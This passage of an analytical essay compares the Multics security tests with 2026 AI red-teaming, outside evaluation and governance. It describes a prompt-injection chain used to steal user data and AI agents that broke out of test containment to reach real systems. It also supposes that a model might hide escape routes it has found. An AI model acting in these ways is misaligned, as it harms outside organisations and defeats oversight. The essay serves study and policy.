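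Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can download a model like Qwen and practise on it in private, as the Air Force team practised at Rome, but this seems to be poor preparation for attacking the best-defended models. The transfer rates may be somewhat too high, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others.

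When the researchers reran attacks on the same models where they had first succeeded, many failed. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT families, which were among the more consistent. One failed attempt to reproduce a reported jailbreak is therefore little reason to dismiss it. On Multics, by contrast, a failure to reproduce an attack meant that somebody had got a condition wrong or had fixed the flaw.

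Repair by retraining has no close equivalent in Multics either. A Multics programmer changed a few instructions and could usually say which calls the change would affect, so MIT could add a test to the validator and leave the rest of the supervisor alone. Retraining adjusts the whole model. It can make the model resist attacks that were not in its training data, but it can also change how the model responds to unrelated requests. OpenAI therefore had to retry its old jailbreaks and count refusals of harmless requests.

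Tests of AI models also go out of date faster. The Air Force team's attacks on the 645 became obsolete when a new processor replaced it, but that was the only hardware change in several years. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and Gray Swan was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra by November. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. A good score on such a test is little evidence that a model will resist new attacks, but the old attacks are still worth running on each release, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was vulnerable to one that its developer could have copied from the internet.

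## How AI red teams work in practice, compared with the Multics team

AI red teams often work under looser arrangements than the Multics team, which knew which claim it was testing, worked for a customer that might buy the system, and had contracts that allowed the attacks.

### What surveys and interviews have found

In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six early red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and a public event at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Broad goals, such as finding any "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Some organisations tested once, while others used the results of each round to decide what to examine next.

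The choice of testers influenced the results. Experts usually had plenty of time and sometimes got a version of the model without its safeguards. Crowdworkers and people at live events had strict time limits, and in one exercise some of them kept eliciting the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. When language models were the attackers, developers scored the replies with classifiers trained on existing datasets, which covered only certain kinds of offensive language. A long list of successful attacks can therefore cover only a small share of the possible failures.

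Organisations published specific examples from only three of the six exercises, and only one organisation released its full set of 38,961 attacks. They usually disclosed the cost of crowdworkers but not of experts. Karger and Schell, by contrast, published the hours and computer charges for each of their attacks, so readers could judge how much effort a spy would need.

Six cases that researchers found through news stories and company reports can't represent the whole field, and all of them are now old. Feffer and colleagues also drew up a list of questions for planning an exercise. Before it starts, the organisers should say which version of the model they are testing, which threat they are testing for and what would count as success. They should also ask whether the testers' resources match a real adversary's, who will see the results and who must fix the problems. The researchers warned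 that without such details, offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater".

Microsoft's red team, set up in 2018, has a more settled routine. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations up to October 2024. The team starts from a possible real-world harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For each attack, it describes the system, the person it is imitating, the techniques, the weakness that let them work, and the impact. That person may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

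The team found that simple methods often worked as well as attacks that require calculations on a model's internals. One model usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the testers wrote the same instructions on a picture. Another operation looked more like the work on Multics:

1. The testers used prompts in a language that is scarce in training data to find out which internal functions the product could call.
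2. They hid an instruction in material the product would read, which made it write a script that ran those functions.
3. They executed the script and copied out users' private data.

A team that tested only the model would have missed this. The Multics team combined weaknesses in a similar way to copy the password file.

Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and product teams have to fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own work, so their paper is better evidence of how the team operates than of how effective it is.

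For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. More than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews suggested that subtle harms to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, and that organisations marginalised the more vulnerable red teamers. Ren and colleagues attribute such problems to resistance, inertia and "mediocracy" within organisations. They also point out that companies have a strong reason not to publish bad results, which could hurt their reputation.

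The interviewees were recruited through social media and each other's contacts, so the study can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. Karger and Schell also had difficulties with Honeywell, but they did not work for it, whereas an internal red teamer who reports an awkward flaw is asking their own employer to delay a product.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

One remedy is to bring in outsiders. In a survey cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98 per cent of respondents agreed, at least somewhat, that leading AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Deciding what those teams may see and publish is harder than agreeing that they should be brought in.

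In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of a central part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released that August. That part concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The rating had previously been "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

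Anthropic based the rating on eight claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another was that the misalignment the company knew about was likely to cause little harm. Anthropic considered it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if a model had a pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report and called the review "relatively lightweight". They assessed an argument and, like MITRE in its 1976 study of the Pentagon's Multics, did not try to break in.

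Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A risk rating that depends on models' limited ability needs to be redone often, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

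Anthropic left some examples out of the public report. METR's reviewers saw them and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, and would still be unable to check METR's interpretation of the examples.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. That is reassuring about this review, but less so about the arrangement, because the public might never learn of a review that a developer had vetoed.

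The terms changed on 15 October, when six METR staff gained almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team and the company gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic could still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted from it most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

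METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

An evaluator with more access sees more trade secrets and can therefore publish a smaller share of what it knows. This problem will be hard to avoid. Karger and Schell faced it less because any user at MIT could already read the Multics source code.

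### How independent an invited evaluator can be

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people from some of those companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

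METR's record partly answers the charge about ties. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would be unlikely to publish that conclusion. However, METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic does not give it any power over the company, so the objection about authority still stands.

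Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the investigators. Rival companies could also learn from the details, which they rarely share in private. Cotra worked on one of METR's investigations and is defending a norm that METR tries to follow, but the point about vagueness is a good one. Honeywell's "secure enough" was vague too, but everyone agreed that a user taking over the machine would refute it, while it is much harder to think of a test result that would refute "somewhat likely".

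### Tests that reached the outside world

The Multics team needed a second computer to rehearse its attacks on. An AI developer can copy a model as often as it likes, but it has to isolate the environment where the copy runs, which has proved difficult with agents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth in transcripts the first search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million.

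In another case, AISI deliberately left the internet connected, which was its standard practice at the time. It asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since changed its practice on internet access.

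In the Multics exercise, the rules against harm applied to a few people who understood them, although even they crashed MIT's machine by accident. The organisers of an AI test have to control the model as well as the testers. Instructions alone did not control the model in AISI's runs, so the test environment has to enforce the limits through network blocks and permissions.

### OpenAI's models as testers of their own containment

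OpenAI had a similar failure in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its revised precautions. According to a detailed Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model now goes through three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. It must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

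During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It tests the containment by having several of its strongest models work together to reach the internet or break out. These attackers are presumably about as capable as the models being contained. They can also work continuously, whereas the Multics team had less than half of one person's time.

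Anderson warned that a failed break-in leaves a system's security unknown. This arrangement adds a further reason for doubt, because a model that wanted to escape later might have a reason not to reveal a hole it had found. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this has happened, but a test that finds no holes is still weaker evidence of security than it would be if the testers' motives were not in question.

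OpenAI did discover one hole through its monitoring. On 20 September, an agent doing a search task in training exploited a mistake in the DNS settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. DNS is the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes after that, and the company stopped the job two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

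The mistake was an ordinary logical flaw of the kind the Multics team looked for. OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers of the system. It also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If most of the delay in September came from people deciding what to do, this control would not have helped much. The system now also stops the job automatically when it detects an internet connection, which may matter more.

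OpenAI also wants to support such decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this type on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation would be hard.

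A good safety case would give red teams a definite claim to attack, which they often lack. If the claim were that no model could reach the internet from a particular environment, a single connection would refute it. At present, OpenAI writes the argument, runs the containment tests and decides whether the result is good enough. An internal safety group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release, but by then staff may already have been using models that have access to the company's source code and internal messages.

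### Seven features compared

| Feature | Multics exercise, 1972–73 | Documented AI practice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Multics is already secure enough for military secrets | Often a graded judgement, such as "low" risk, or a failure rate |
| Sponsor | The Air Force, a prospective buyer | Usually the developer, though AISI tests for the British government |
| Independence | The team did not work for the vendor, but its leaders had helped to build Multics and wanted changes | Developers employ many testers and invite most of the others |
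| Access | Source code and ordinary accounts at MIT, with privileged accounts only at Air Force sites | Ranges from sending prompts to near-employee access for six METR staff |
| Rehearsal copy | A second Multics machine at Rome | Models are easy to copy, but some test environments have been connected to real systems |
| Rules of engagement | Contracts allowed security testing, and the team aimed to do no real harm | Vary between tests, and some agents have gone beyond the scope set for them |
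| Who must act on the result | Honeywell, if it wanted the Pentagon's business | The developer, or a product team within it |

AI testers with the best access now see far more of a company's internal work than the Multics team saw of Honeywell's, but the difference in who sponsors the testing is more important. Karger and Schell had a reason to find flaws, and anyone who suspected them of exaggerating could rerun the attack. A tester whom the developer pays or invites may have a reason to overlook a problem, and rerunning the reported attacks won't show readers what the tester didn't try.

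Government testing avoids some of this because AISI does not depend on developers for its income, and it has published results that embarrassed them. But it still needs their cooperation for early access to a model, as its failed attempt to check the repairs to GPT-5.5 showed.

### What laws and codes require

The European Union imposes the strongest legal duty to red-team AI models. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing aimed at identifying and reducing those risks. The article does not require independent testers.

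Developers may sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

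International commitments are even looser. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines. That wording lets each company decide when outside testing is appropriate.

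Companies' own documents can be just as permissive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", drawing on model evaluations among other sources.

Article 55, SB 53 and the Paris Call, unlike the Orange Book, set no minimum number of testers, attacks or hours. The Orange Book's figures were so low that copying them would achieve little. A more useful rule might specify who chooses the testers, what access they get and what they may publish, since the METR reviews show how much depends on those terms.

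### Should AI red teams adopt the methods of cyber red teams?

Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Cyber red teams imitate realistic adversaries and agree in advance on formal rules of engagement, which define what the testers may attack and how they will report their findings. These rules make both sides accountable. The field has also built tools that let teams repeat a test on a new version of a system.

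The recent incidents support this argument. Some tests reached real systems, which better rules and network isolation might have prevented. Microsoft's theft of private data through a chain of weaknesses also shows why testers need ordinary security skills.

Other researchers think the security model leaves out too much. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the field concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects what happens when models, users and institutions interact. They want teams with broader skills to examine the whole process of development and use. Ren and colleagues reach a similar view from their interviews and recommend research with users throughout development.

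Many AI harms have no agreed specification. On Multics, an access control list specified whether Smith could read the stock records, so anyone could tell whether an attack had succeeded. No such list defines when a joke becomes a harmful stereotype, or when sympathetic advice to a distressed teenager becomes dangerous. Feffer and colleagues separate "consentive" risks, which are well defined, from "dissentive" ones, which are not. A security expert has no special authority on dissentive risks, and people from the affected group may notice a harm that the expert would miss. There may also be no adversary, only a user who trusts a bad answer.

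Supporters of cyber practice can reply that formal rules don't require everyone to agree about harm. A company can still record who decided what counted as harmful, whom it consulted and who must respond. Supporters can also cite the crowdworkers who kept producing the same easy failure as an example of what happens when testers have no particular threat in mind. Microsoft already uses one framework for both kinds of problem, since the person its team imitates may be malicious or innocent.

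Critics also respond that formal accountability can make people less honest during a test. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan, who warned that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people share less about possible weaknesses when they treat it as one. A checklist built around attackers may also direct most of the time and money to the harms that are easiest to count.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Cyber practice is the obvious model when an attacker is trying to make an agent forward someone's mail, because the organisers can define success precisely. It is a poor guide to testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English, because the testers need to know the users and a reasonable standard of care. The case for naming the person who must act on a result is equally strong in both situations. The warning about audits is mainly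 a reason to let testers explore freely before anyone grades the product.

### Who can make a developer act

The Air Force could press a reluctant Honeywell to add mandatory controls by offering a contract, waiting before buying and pointing to the break-ins. It also had a reason to do so, because its own secrets would leak if Multics's security failed.

Some buyers of AI products are in much the same position. If a bank's AI assistant forwards customers' mail to a stranger, the bank will bear part of the cost, so it has a reason to demand that the version it is buying be tested and fixed before it signs. Its influence depends on how much the developer wants its business and whether a rival offers better terms. A buyer has much less influence over an open-weight model, since anyone can download it without negotiating.

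The Pentagon is a buyer again, but in 2026 it used its power to oppose a developer's restrictions. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A powerful customer may insist on changes other than those a safety tester would recommend.

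Buyers are also badly placed to prevent the worst harms. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought the product. A model that escapes during training may have no customers yet. Somebody other than the buyer has to hold the power to prevent these harms.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, and the criticism is correct about power. A bank supervisor has legal authority, and the bank can't dismiss them. METR can publish a warning, which may embarrass the company or prompt a regulator to look into it, but it can't stop a training run.

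Regulators have more power in Europe than in the United States. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the United States, the argument is partly over whether state or federal government should be able to intervene. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the campaigner Nathan Calvin's objection that a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress would override much state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous systems. Calvin also objected that the bill would set a very high bar for federal officials to block them. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

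For now, a model's developer mostly decides whether to delay or withdraw it in the United States. OpenAI did stop its own training in September, at some cost. Honeywell could also have fixed Multics without being asked, but the Air Force did not have to rely on that because it could refuse to buy the system.
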